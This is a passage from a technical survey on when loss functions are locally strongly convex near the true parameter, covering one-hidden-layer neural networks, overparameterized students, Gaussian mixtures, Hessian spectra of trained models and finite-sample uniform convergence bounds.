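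Zhong and colleagues work with the sample loss, which complicates the ReLU case. On a single example, a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its incoming weights, so wherever the Hessian of the sample loss exists, it is the average outer product of the gradients and has no negative eigenvalues, even far from the teacher. The nonconvexity is all in the kinks, where the slope can suddenly drop. For example, if a one-neuron student max(0, w) has to match the label 1, its loss is flat for negative w and falls for w between 0 and 1, so the slope drops from 0 to −1 at w = 0. A positive definite Hessian between the kinks does not rule out such drops. For ReLU, then, the theorem is weaker than local strong convexity of the sample loss, and the accompanying guarantee for gradient descent covers only smooth activations.

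### Cross-entropy

Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, turned to classification. Their network averages k sigmoid neurons, which gives a number H(x) between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability H(x). Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of this model, so the Hessian at the true parameter is the Fisher information,

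E[∇H ∇Hᵀ / (H(1 − H))].

The numerator is the matrix from squared loss. Dividing by H(1 − H), which is at most 1/4, multiplies it by at least 4, and averaging over the neurons divides it by k². The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least 4ρ/(k²κ²λ).

The denominator H(1 − H) helps at the true parameter but makes the rest of the proof harder, because dividing by it when H is close to 0 or 1 can make the Hessian very large and its changes harder to control. Fu and colleagues assume that the teacher's weight vectors have length at most 1, and show that within a distance of 0.7 of the true parameter, the population Hessian changes by at most C/k^(3/2) per unit of distance, for some constant C. Dividing the curvature by this rate gives a radius proportional to ρ/(√k κ²λ).

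Fu and colleagues also strengthened the result for finite samples. Zhong and colleagues' bound on the Hessian holds with high probability at any one W chosen independently of the data, so their gradient descent needs fresh data at every step. Fu and colleagues' bound holds at all points of the ball at once, so gradient descent can reuse a fixed dataset. Because the labels are random, the minimiser of the sample loss is only close to W*.

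Fu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a simple convolutional network, in which every neuron applies the same weight vector to its own non-overlapping part of the input. Their bounds do not depend on κ or λ. The neurons all change together, so one neuron's change cannot systematically cancel another's.

*Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) avoids the kinks in ReLU by comparing the gradients of the sample and population losses instead of their Hessians. Its theorem allows noisy labels and covers gradient descent that reuses the same data at every step. It guarantees convergence from a warm start but does not establish that the sample loss is convex.

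The table compares the four results, leaving out constant factors. All assume standard normal inputs and fixed outgoing weights.

| Work | Loss and labels | Radius | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and colleagues | Squared loss, ReLU, no noise, perpendicular neurons | Positive, but no size given | Population loss only |
| Zhong and colleagues, ReLU case | Squared loss, no noise | s₁/(k²κ⁵λ²) | d k²κ⁸λ², times powers of log d |
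| Fu and colleagues | Cross-entropy, sigmoid, random labels | ρ/(√k κ²λ) | d k⁵κ⁴λ²/ρ², times log² d |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Squared loss, ReLU, noise of size ν | s_k/(k²κ³λ), for convergence only | d k⁹κ¹⁰λ⁴(‖W*‖² + ν²)/s_k², times a logarithm |

As in the occupation model, none of the radii shrinks as d grows. They do shrink as the number of neurons grows, and for a badly conditioned teacher λ can make them exponentially small in k. Because the constants are unspecified, we cannot tell from the formulas whether the guaranteed radius for a particular network is close to the upper limit of 0.56 for perpendicular ReLU neurons.

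### What the proofs assume and real training lacks

The local convexity depends heavily on the inputs being normally distributed. This makes the inputs of perpendicular neurons independent, keeps each neuron active about half the time, and means that different neurons are often active separately. Real data may lack these properties. For example, suppose the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, and the teacher's weights are all positive. Every ReLU neuron is then active on every image, so the network is linear near the teacher. Adding a vector to one neuron's weights and subtracting it from another's leaves the output unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction.

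The student must also have the same number of neurons as the teacher. A smaller student generally cannot match the teacher. If the student has one extra neuron, two of its neurons can share a direction, and the two-neuron formula gives zero curvature at γ = 0.

Local convexity can fail when the outgoing weights are trained too. Suppose the network is one ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, both positive and both trained, and the teacher has v = w = 1. Every pair on the curve vw = 1 gives the same network as the teacher. The midpoint of any two different points on this curve has vw > 1, so the loss is higher there than at either point. The two points can be arbitrarily close to (1, 1), so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of the teacher.

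Deeper ReLU networks have this problem at every hidden neuron. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have it in their attention layers. These layers compute scores that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. Two trained matrices, Q and K, affect the scores only through the product QKᵀ, so doubling Q and halving K leaves every score the same.

Zhong and colleagues left deeper networks to future work, and Fu and colleagues left ReLU-like activations and more general architectures. In deeper ReLU networks and transformers, local convexity can hold only after the scales are fixed, for instance by holding some weights constant or training the product QKᵀ as a single matrix. Even then, a proof would have to show that no other combination of weight changes cancels in the network's output, and it could not assume that the inputs to later layers are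 normally distributed.

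## When does local strong convexity fail, and what replaces it?

Local strong convexity fails when the loss has zero curvature in some direction at the true parameter. In some models this happens only at special parameter values, but it always happens when a student network has more neurons than its teacher. Gradient descent can still converge in these cases, and its speed depends on how the loss grows in the flat directions.

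### A true parameter with zero curvature

Suppose the true parameter in the running example, where y has mean θ², is θ* = 0 instead of 1. The population loss is then ½θ⁴ plus a constant. Its second derivative, 6θ², is never negative, so the loss is convex everywhere, and 0 is its only minimiser. But the second derivative is zero at 0, as is the Fisher information, (2θ*)², so the loss is not strongly convex in any neighbourhood of the true parameter.

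This slows gradient descent. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, θ follows dθ/dt = −2θ³. The solution satisfies

1/θ(t)² = 1/θ(0)² + 4t,

so θ approaches 0 like 1/(2√t), and getting ten times closer takes about 100 times as long. With θ* = 1 the distance eventually shrinks like e^(−4t), and each tenfold reduction takes the same time as the last. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, suffers too. Near θ* = 1 it roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, but on ½θ⁴ it only multiplies θ by 2/3.

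Estimation also becomes harder. Up to a constant, the sample loss is ½(θ² − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of the n observations. Its second derivative at θ = 0 is −2ȳ.

- If ȳ is positive, which happens in half of all samples, the true parameter is a local maximum of the sample loss, and the minimisers are √ȳ and −√ȳ.
- If ȳ is negative, the sample loss is strongly convex everywhere and its minimiser is exactly 0.

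When ȳ is positive, the error is of order n^(−1/4), because ȳ is of order n^(−1/2). With 10,000 observations, the median error is then about 0.08, compared with 0.003 when θ* = 1. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, rather than the four times needed when θ* = 1. The slower rate does not make predictions less accurate, because the estimate of the mean θ² still has an error of order n^(−1/2).

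### What one extra neuron does to the minima

Safran and colleagues proved local strong convexity for students the same size as a ReLU teacher with perpendicular neurons, and also described the global minima of larger students. At these minima, each student neuron is a non-negative multiple of one teacher neuron, and the coefficients for each teacher neuron add up to 1. For example, a student with one extra neuron can copy all but one of the teacher's neurons and split the last one, v, into αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1.

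The extra neuron connects minima that were isolated before. Suppose the student's neurons are v₁, v₂ and 0. Gradually moving v₁ from the first neuron to the third, then v₂ from the second to the first, then v₁ from the third to the second gives v₂, v₁ and 0. This swaps the first two neurons without raising the loss. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, proved that if the teacher has k neurons and the student has at least 2k − 1, a path of at most four straight segments connects any two global minima.

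Safran and colleagues proved that local convexity fails when the student has more neurons than the teacher and the inputs have at least two dimensions. Under these conditions, every neighbourhood of a global minimum at which no student neuron is zero contains a point with negative curvature. A continuous family of minima does not by itself imply this, because the minima αv and (1 − α)v form a straight segment, and a convex loss can be flat along a segment.

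A calculation with one teacher neuron v of length 1 and two student neurons shows why. We start at the minimum where both student neurons equal v/2 and turn them through a small angle γ, so that both equal w/2 for some w of length 1. We then add a small vector to one and subtract it from the other.

- Both neurons are active on the same inputs, so their changes cancel to first order. The Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian is zero in this direction.
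- The residual term depends on the prediction error where the neurons switch on, at inputs with w·x = 0. The student outputs 0 there, while the teacher's output is positive on half of these inputs. Pulling the neurons apart raises the student's output near these inputs and so reduces the error.

The curvature in the steepest such direction is −(2/π) sin γ. For γ = 0.1, or about 6°, this is −0.064. Since γ can be as small as we like, there is negative curvature arbitrarily close to the minimum. Other teacher neurons do not change the result if the student matches them exactly.

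### Two student neurons sharing one teacher neuron

Now keep the sum of the two student neurons equal to v and let them point in different directions, at v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. If both neurons are active on an input, their outputs add up to v·x, which is correct. If neither is active, the output is 0, which is also correct. The student is wrong only if exactly one is active. This happens with probability of order ε, and the error is then of order ε too. The mean squared error is therefore of order ε³, and an exact calculation gives

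loss ≈ (4/(3π)) ε³ ≈ 0.42 ε³.

A single student neuron at v + εu has a loss of about ¼ε², which at ε = 0.01 is about 60 times the loss of the pair. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, found the same change from quadratic to cubic loss growth in a related network.

This family of points also violates the two usual substitutes for convexity. One-point strong convexity requires the inner product of the gradient and the displacement from the minimiser to be at least a constant times the squared distance, but here their ratio is about 2ε/π, which tends to zero. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant times the excess loss, and that ratio is about 6ε/π, which also tends to zero. Safran and colleagues used points of this kind to prove that both conditions fail near every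 global minimum of a larger student at which no neuron is zero. One-point strong convexity clearly fails at the neighbouring minima, because the gradient is zero there. Their theorems are stronger because they hold even when each neuron can move only perpendicular to itself, which excludes moving along the family of minima.

Safran and colleagues also showed that one-point strong convexity holds in most directions. They considered a minimum at which m student neurons share each teacher vector equally. Let gᵢ be the sum of the displacements of the neurons sharing teacher vector i, and let g be the sum over all neurons. For small displacements perpendicular to the neurons, the curvature along the displacement, multiplied by its squared length, is at least

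¼(‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²),

minus an error that shrinks faster than the squared length. This bound is close to zero only if the displacements nearly cancel for every teacher vector. If the neurons move in independent random directions, it averages about 0.34 times the squared length, for any m.

Gradient descent quickly removes the parts of the displacement that do not cancel across neurons, because the loss curves upward there, leaving those that do. The remaining displacement is therefore not in a random direction. Safran and colleagues analysed a version that adds the same small random vector to every neuron at each step, which stops the displacements from cancelling. They proved that it gets within any chosen squared distance δ of the minimum, provided the error term in their bound is never harmful. They checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it. The guaranteed number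 of steps grows roughly as 1/δ⁴.

### Slow convergence without these conditions

Plain gradient descent can also converge. On the path where the student's neurons are v/2 ± εu, gradient flow gives dε/dt = −(2/π)ε², so ε falls like π/(2t) and the loss falls like 1.6/t³. For a student of the same size as its teacher and near it, the loss would fall exponentially.

Zhou and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Their network uses the absolute value |w·x| as its activation and ties each student neuron's outgoing weight to the length of its incoming weight vector. The teacher has r neurons, whose directions differ by at least some angle. Once the loss L is below a threshold,

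‖∇L‖ ≥ κL, with κ of order 1/√(r w_max),

where w_max is the length of the teacher's longest weight vector. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition would require the gradient to be at least a multiple of √L, which is much larger than L when L is small. Even the weaker bound rules out any critical point below the threshold except the global minima. It also gives a rate. Under gradient flow,

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −κ²L²,

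so 1/L grows at a rate of at least κ², and L is at most 1/(κ²t). For gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to reach a loss of e is proportional to 1/e. Neither this number nor the threshold depends on how many neurons the student has.

The proof groups the student neurons by their closest teacher neuron and adds up each group, weighting each neuron by its length. One part of the prediction error depends only on the differences between these sums and the teacher neurons. Its mean square is strongly convex in those differences, as it would be for a student the same size as the teacher. The other part comes from inputs for which some neurons in a group are active and others are not, as in the cubic example.

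Zhou and colleagues chose the absolute value because some ReLU teachers cannot be identified from their outputs. For example, suppose a ReLU teacher has three neurons whose weight vectors have equal length and lie at 120° to one another. The vectors sum to zero, and max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so reversing all three leaves the network's output unchanged. A student with the reversed vectors therefore has zero loss, although none of its neurons points in the same direction as a teacher neuron.

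### Fast convergence along a smooth set of minima

Some losses with a continuum of minima are much easier to minimise. One is the loss of a single ReLU neuron whose incoming weight w and outgoing weight v are both trained, which is not convex in any neighbourhood of the teacher v = w = 1. For positive weights and standard normal inputs it is L = ¼(vw − 1)², and a direct calculation gives

‖∇L‖² = (v² + w²) L.

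Near the teacher, v² + w² is about 2, so the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² ≈ 2L, so it shrinks like e^(−2t). The flow converges to some point on the curve of minima, vw = 1.

Rebjock and Boumal explained what such losses have in common by comparing four conditions that can hold near a set of minimisers with the same loss. In the table, distance is measured to the nearest point of the set, and μ is a positive constant.

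| Condition | What it requires near the set |
|---|---|
| Quadratic growth | Excess loss ≥ (μ/2) × distance² |
| Error bound | ‖∇L‖ ≥ μ × distance |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ × excess loss |
| Morse-Bott | The set is a smooth curve or surface, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction perpendicular to it |

If the loss is twice continuously differentiable, each condition implies the other three in some neighbourhood, with the same constant μ or one only slightly smaller. All four therefore give linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. In the example above, the Hessian at the teacher has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve of minima, so the Morse-Bott condition holds with μ = 1.

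The Morse-Bott condition can fail when the student has more neurons than the teacher. Suppose a teacher has 10 perpendicular neurons and 100 inputs, and a student has 11 neurons, two of which share a teacher neuron. If one of those two moves by a and the other by −a, their effects on the output cancel to first order, which gives 100 independent directions of zero curvature. One of these runs along the family of minima, and the loss grows like the cube of the distance along the other 99, which are perpendicular to it. Zero curvature in those 99 directions violates the Morse-Bott condition, so the other three conditions fail too.

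Overparameterised regression can satisfy the conditions. Suppose a smooth model has more parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly. Rebjock and Boumal show that the squared loss on those examples is Morse-Bott if the matrix of its outputs' gradients has constant rank near the set of perfect fits. This rank can drop when two neurons of a student network coincide, because their gradients are then identical. The result also concerns only the fit to the training data, and the set of perfect fits may include parameters far from the truth.

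*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves the Morse-Bott condition for most of a family of critical points in a model with softmax attention, the mechanism used in transformers. The conditions also help algorithms faster than gradient descent, such as Nesterov's method, which adds a multiple of the previous step to each new one. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* (Feng and Yuan, 2026) proves that under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, Nesterov's method converges locally as fast as it does near a strongly convex minimum. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest positive one, the paper's formulas imply that the method reduces the error a thousandfold in about 56 steps, compared with about 345 for gradient descent at a strongly convex minimum.

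### Gaussian mixtures with too many components

Mixtures of Gaussians have the same problem as larger students when the model has more components than the data distribution has. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, begin with data from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and identity covariance. The model is a mixture of two normals with identity covariance and unknown means μ₁ and μ₂. The mixing weights are fixed at 1/2, so the only minimum is μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.

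In one dimension, moving both means to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. Moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it by about 0.000025, because the mixture still has mean 0 and its variance rises only from 1 to 1.01. The loss grows with the square of the distance when the means move in the same direction, and with the fourth power when they move in opposite directions.

The loss is not convex near the minimum either. If both means equal s, the curvature in the direction that separates them is −s²/2. As with the two ReLU neurons that had turned together, separating two components lowers the loss when both are at the same wrong point.

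Wang and colleagues call the set of points along which the loss grows slowly a ravine. They considered a general mixture in which a cluster of model components has gathered near each true component, with the correct total weight. They proved that the curvature is zero in exactly those directions that leave the weighted average of the means in every cluster unchanged. In these directions too, the loss grows at least as fast as a constant times the fourth power of the distance.

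Gradient descent reaches the ravine quickly but then moves slowly along it. The remedy, a method that Davis and colleagues introduced in 2025, alternates several ordinary gradient steps with one long step that uses the Polyak step size,

(current loss − minimum loss) / ‖∇L‖².

On ½θ⁴, the loss in the running example with θ* = 0, a Polyak step multiplies θ by ¾ however close θ is to 0. Wang and colleagues use x² + y⁴ as a model problem, where ordinary gradient steps shrink x and Polyak steps then shrink y. They proved that the combined method converges at a nearly linear rate if it starts close enough to a minimum. If the total weight of a cluster differs from the weight of its true component, the method converges only until the loss is of the order of the squared relative difference. Updating the weights as well lowers this limit.

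Slow convergence is therefore avoidable even with extra components. However, the Polyak step requires the minimum loss or a lower bound on it, which is a practical difficulty. The minimum is zero for the Kullback-Leibler divergence but usually unknown for the negative log-likelihood.

### Curvature that fades with noise

In other models the curvature at the truth is positive in every direction but becomes extremely small as the noise grows. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Maximum Likelihood Estimation for the Discrete Orbit Recovery Model*, studied a simplified version of cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a molecule from noisy images taken at unknown angles. Each observation is

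y = gθ* + σε,

where g is a random and unobserved rotation from a known finite group, ε is standard normal noise, and σ is the noise level. The analyst can recover θ* only up to a rotation from the group.

When the noise is low, the analyst can tell which rotation produced each observation, and the Fisher information is close to 1/σ² in every direction, as if the rotation had been observed. When the noise is high, the analyst can learn about θ* only from averages over many observations, such as the mean, variances and third moments. The variance of an average of ℓ-th powers grows as σ^(2ℓ). Fan and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of the Fisher information therefore fall into groups of order σ⁻², σ⁻⁴, σ⁻⁶ and so on.

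Suppose θ* is a point in the plane and g rotates it by 0°, 120° or 240°. The observations have mean zero whatever θ* is. Their second moments determine the distance of θ* from the origin, but only their third moments determine its angle. The curvature is of order σ⁻⁴ in the radial direction and σ⁻⁶ around the circle. If σ doubles, it therefore takes 16 times as many observations to estimate the distance equally well, and 64 times as many for the angle. If the group instead consists of the cyclic shifts of a signal with 100 entries, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of order σ⁻², 50 of order σ⁻⁴, and 49 of order σ⁻⁶.

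The convex region also shrinks as σ grows. At a point just inside the circle through θ*, the loss falls towards the circle, with a slope of order σ⁻⁴ times the distance to it. A straight step along the tangent moves slightly outwards, which reduces the loss. This reduction outweighs the σ⁻⁶ curvature once the distance to the circle exceeds about σ⁻², so the radius of the convex region in the original coordinates falls at least as fast as σ⁻².

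A change of coordinates removes this problem. For the three rotations, the new coordinates can be the squared distance from the origin and a suitable cubic polynomial, both unchanged by the rotations. Fan and colleagues proved that, in such coordinates, the loss is strongly convex in a neighbourhood of θ* whose size does not depend on σ. The curvature still varies greatly between directions, so gradient descent can remain slow. In the running example, using the mean θ² as the parameter has a similar effect.

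### Hessians measured in trained networks

Networks trained on real data have no known true parameter, but researchers can still measure the Hessian at the trained weights. They usually find a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the loss landscape as connected wide valleys instead of separate basins.

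Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace most of the small eigenvalues to symmetries that the activation function almost preserves. In a two-layer network without an activation function, multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, this makes 400 of the 460 eigenvalues zero at the teacher's parameters. When Kühn and Rosenow gradually introduced ReLU, only the 20 symmetries that rescale individual neurons remained exact, and the other zero eigenvalues became positive. With full ReLU, there were 63 large eigenvalues, 377 small ones and 20 zeros. The positive curvature in directions that leave the set of minima is compatible with linear convergence, but the smallest positive eigenvalues make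 it slow.

They found a similar pattern in a network with 410,880 weights trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. After they rescaled the inputs to equalise the variance of the 100 main directions, the corresponding network without activation functions predicted 900 high-curvature directions. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian covered about 95% of the space spanned by those directions. The trained network had a test accuracy of 53%, and its weights were not exactly at a critical point.

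Extra neurons should add mostly flat directions. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students of different sizes by counting how many leading Hessian eigenvectors were needed to recover most of a trained student's performance. Each neuron had 21 parameters, but the count rose by 10.8 per added neuron while the student was smaller than the teacher, and by only 1.7 after that. On MNIST, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The widths tested may have been too small for the task, or real data may not have a fixed complexity comparable to the teacher's size.

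In a direction where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the loss may be exactly flat or grow like a higher power of the distance, and which of these happens determines whether convergence is fast. We can distinguish the two cases using V(c), the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within c of the minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that V(c) typically shrinks like c^λ as c tends to zero. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. In the running example, λ is ½ at θ* = 1 and ¼ at θ* = 0.

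*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) bounds the rank of the Hessian, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, above by 2λ. Any gap between the two comes from growth in the loss that the Hessian doesn't capture. For two student neurons sharing one teacher neuron with 100 inputs, the rank is 100. The loss grows cubically in another 99 directions, each of which adds ⅔ to 2λ, so 2λ is 100 + 99 × ⅔ = 166.

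Measurements on language models are harder to relate to local convexity. *HessFormer* (2025) measured the Hessian of a trained language model on news text and on random data. The spectrum had a few large eigenvalues and a long tail on the news text, but a peak near zero and no large eigenvalues on the random data. So the measured curvature depends heavily on the data as well as the weights.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues, so the weights do not minimise the loss on that text. But OpenAI trained the model on other data, which Granziol and Juarev did not have. They ran 10 iterations of the estimation method and call the result only indicative. It therefore does not show whether the model's own training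 loss is convex, or has positive curvature across its minima, near the trained weights.

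## Does local convexity survive when the loss is computed from a finite sample?

Local convexity survives if the population loss is strongly convex near θ* and the sample is large enough relative to the number of parameters. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset moves down the sample loss, whose Hessian is an average over n observations.

In the running example with θ* = 1, the loss from a single observation has negative curvature at the true parameter for about 2.3% of observations. For a sample of n observations with mean ȳ, the second derivative there is 6 − 2ȳ, which is negative only if ȳ exceeds 3. The variance of ȳ is 1/n, so the chance of this is 0.23% for two observations, 0.003% for four, and about one in 8 billion for ten.

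Keeping the loss convex on a whole ball takes more data. The second derivative is 6θ² − 2ȳ, which differs from its population value by 2(ȳ − 1) at every θ. The sample loss is therefore convex on the ball of radius r around θ* only if this error is smaller than the population curvature at the ball's inner edge, θ = 1 − r.

| Radius r | Population curvature at the inner edge | Observations needed for a 97.5% chance of convexity |
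|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.84 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | about 600 |
| 0.42 | 0.018 | about 45,000 |

The number of observations n needed for the sample loss to be convex on the ball grows as one over the square of the population curvature. At r = 0.423, where that curvature reaches zero, the sample loss is convex on the ball for only half of samples, however large n is.

### Why it is not enough to check one direction at a time

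In this example a single number, ȳ, determines the error in the Hessian everywhere. With many parameters, the error depends on the direction and usually on θ as well.

In linear regression with 1,000 independent standard normal features, 200 observations and noise of variance 1, the population Hessian is the identity, so the curvature is 1 in every direction. In a direction chosen before seeing the data, the sample curvature is the average of 200 squared standard normal variables, which is typically within about 0.1 of 1. But the sample Hessian has rank 200, so the sample curvature is exactly zero in 800 perpendicular directions, which depend on the data.

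A useful guarantee must therefore hold in all directions and at all points of a ball at once, which is called uniform convergence. Mei and colleagues proved it for the gradient and the Hessian. For a loss with d parameters on a ball of radius r, the argument for the Hessian has four steps.

1. Fix a point θ and a direction v. The sample curvature vᵀ∇²Lₙ(θ)v is an average of n independent terms. By Bernstein's inequality, the chance that it misses its mean by more than a small amount t is at most 2 exp(−c n t²/τ⁴), where τ measures the noise in one observation and c is a constant.
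2. Cover the unit ball of directions with at most 12ᵈ points, so that every direction is within ¼ of one of them. The norm of the error in the Hessian is at most twice the largest error along these directions.
3. Cover the ball of parameters with at most (3r/ε)ᵈ points, so that every θ is within ε of one of them. The chance that any pair of covering points fails is at most the number of pairs, (36r/ε)ᵈ, times the chance that one pair fails.
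4. Between covering points, bound the change in the Hessian by ε times its average rate of change. A small enough ε makes this negligible.

The number of pairs is enormous, but only its logarithm matters, because the chance of failure in step 1 is exponentially small in n. With d = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, there are up to 4 × 10³⁵ pairs, and the logarithm of that number is 82. In general the logarithm is d log(36r/ε). The proof takes ε smaller than a power of 1/(nd), which costs only a factor of order log n. The result is that, with high probability,

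‖∇²Lₙ(θ) − ∇²L(θ)‖ ≤ τ² √(C d log n / n) for every θ in the ball,

provided n is at least C d log d. The gradient satisfies the same bound with τ in place of τ². The constant C depends on the accepted chance of failure and on the size of the ball.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- the gradient of the loss on one observation has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution;
- the curvature on one observation, in any direction, has tails no heavier than those of an exponential distribution;
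- the Hessian on one observation changes at a finite rate as θ moves, and the average of this rate grows no faster than a power of d.

ReLU networks violate the last assumption, because their gradients can jump.

### What the sample loss inherits

Suppose every eigenvalue of the population Hessian is at least μ on some ball around θ*. Once the error in the Hessian is below μ/2, every eigenvalue of the sample Hessian on that ball is at least μ/2. Getting the error that low takes a sample of order τ⁴ d log n/μ². Lower curvature therefore requires a larger sample, as in the table above. This also helps explain why the sample sizes in the neural network theorems grow so quickly when the teacher is badly conditioned.

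The minimiser moves too. The population gradient is zero at θ*, but the sample gradient there is of order τ√(d log n/n). With curvature of at least μ/2, the sample loss has its minimum within

(2τ/μ) √(C d log n / n)

of θ*, as long as this distance is smaller than the radius of the ball. A small convex region therefore needs a large sample, since halving the radius roughly quadruples the number of observations that this argument needs to place the minimum inside it.

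Outside the ball, the gradient bound prevents new minima from appearing wherever the population gradient is clearly nonzero. A bound on the loss itself would not prevent this. The function ½x² + 0.001 cos(100x) is within 0.001 of a parabola everywhere but has several local minima near zero, because its second derivative ranges from −9 to 11.

Mei and colleagues combined the two bounds to describe the whole landscape. They assumed that every eigenvalue of the population Hessian is clearly positive or clearly negative wherever the gradient is small. With enough data, the critical points of the sample loss match those of the population loss one to one, and the Hessians at matched points have the same number of negative eigenvalues. In the running example, the critical points move from −1, 0 and 1 to −√ȳ, 0 and √ȳ. The match fails only if ȳ is zero or negative, which has probability 16% for one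 observation and 0.08% for ten.

Mei and colleagues give a regression example with a loss that limits the influence of outliers. The model is y = x·θ* + ε, and the loss is ρ(y − x·θ), where ρ may level off for large residuals. A common choice is Tukey's loss, which is constant for residuals of magnitude above a cutoff κ and has negative curvature for magnitudes between about 0.45κ and κ. With standard normal noise and the cutoff of 4.685 used in their simulations, the loss has negative curvature at θ* for about 3.6% of observations.

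For a bounded loss ρ, the curvature at θ* can be calculated from g(z), the average of ρ′(z + ε) over the noise ε. If the noise is symmetric and ρ is even, the population Hessian at θ* is g′(0) times the average of xxᵀ. The Fisher information does not explain this curvature, because a bounded loss cannot be the negative logarithm of a probability density. The slope of the population loss along Δ = θ − θ* is E[g(x·Δ) x·Δ]. If g(z) is positive for all positive z, this slope is positive whenever Δ is not zero, so the population loss has only one minimum even though it is not convex.

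Mei and colleagues proved that the sample loss also has exactly one local minimum in the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ r if n is at least a constant times d log d. They assumed that:

- ρ is even and never decreases as the residual grows in size, and its first three derivatives are bounded;
- the noise is symmetric, g(z) is positive for z > 0, and g′(0) is positive;
- the features have mean zero, tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and some variance in every direction;
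- the length of θ* is at most r/3.

The assumption about g holds if the noise has a positive density that decreases away from zero. The constant depends on the loss, the noise and r, but not on n or d.

Their simulations of a similar classification problem agree with this scaling. For each sample size, they generated 100 datasets and ran gradient descent from 10 random starts on each. The share of datasets on which all 10 runs reached the same point rose quickly from 0 to 1 when n was roughly proportional to d log d. When the runs reached different points, they often ended on the boundary of the ball.

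### Sparse problems with fewer observations than parameters

If n is smaller than d, the sample loss in linear regression cannot be strongly convex, because at least d − n eigenvalues of its Hessian are zero. With noisy features, some of these eigenvalues become negative. Loh and Wainwright (2015), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, consider regression in which the analyst observes z = x + w instead of the true features x. If the measurement noise w has known variance σ² in each coordinate, the average of zzᵀ is too large by σ² times the identity I. The corrected loss subtracts the excess:

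Lₙ(θ) = ½θᵀ(ZᵀZ/n − σ²I)θ − (Zᵀy/n)·θ,

where the rows of Z are the observed features. The population version is convex everywhere. But with 1,000 features, 200 observations and σ² = 0.25, at least 800 eigenvalues of the sample Hessian equal −0.25 at every θ, including θ*.

The true parameter can still be recovered if it is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries are nonzero, with k much smaller than n. Write ‖Δ‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Δ. Restricted strong convexity requires that, for every displacement Δ of length at most 1,

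(∇Lₙ(θ* + Δ) − ∇Lₙ(θ*))·Δ ≥ a‖Δ‖² − b (log d/n) ‖Δ‖₁²,

with a and b positive constants. A similar condition covers longer displacements. Under ordinary strong convexity, b would be zero.

The last term allows negative curvature only in directions that spread over many coordinates. If Δ has k nonzero entries, ‖Δ‖₁² is at most k‖Δ‖², so the right-hand side is positive once n exceeds (b/a) k log d. If all d entries have the same size, ‖Δ‖₁² is d‖Δ‖², and the condition may require nothing when n is below d.

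A penalty keeps the estimate away from the spread-out directions. The simplest adds λ‖θ‖₁ to the loss, together with an upper limit on ‖θ‖₁. Let ν be the difference between a stationary point of the penalised loss and θ*. Let ν_A contain the k largest entries of ν and ν_B the others. For a suitable λ, Loh and Wainwright's proof arrives at

2a‖ν‖² ≤ 3λ‖ν_A‖₁ − λ‖ν_B‖₁.

The left-hand side is not negative, so ‖ν_B‖₁ is at most 3‖ν_A‖₁. Most of the error is therefore concentrated on a few coordinates, where the loss does have positive curvature. Since ‖ν_A‖₁ is at most √k ‖ν‖, it also follows that

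‖ν‖ ≤ 3λ√k/(2a).

The penalty has to outweigh the noise in the gradient, so its weight λ must be of order √(log d/n). Every stationary point, including any local minimum where gradient descent might stop, then has error of order √(k log d/n), which is about as small as any method can achieve. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 92 and d log d is about 92,000, although the corresponding sample sizes also depend on unspecified constants.

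The theorem also covers some nonconvex penalties, provided their negative curvature is small enough compared with a. In Loh and Wainwright's simulations with such penalties, different starting points led to different local optima, but all were about equally far from the true parameter. Performance deteriorated when the penalty's negative curvature was much larger than a.

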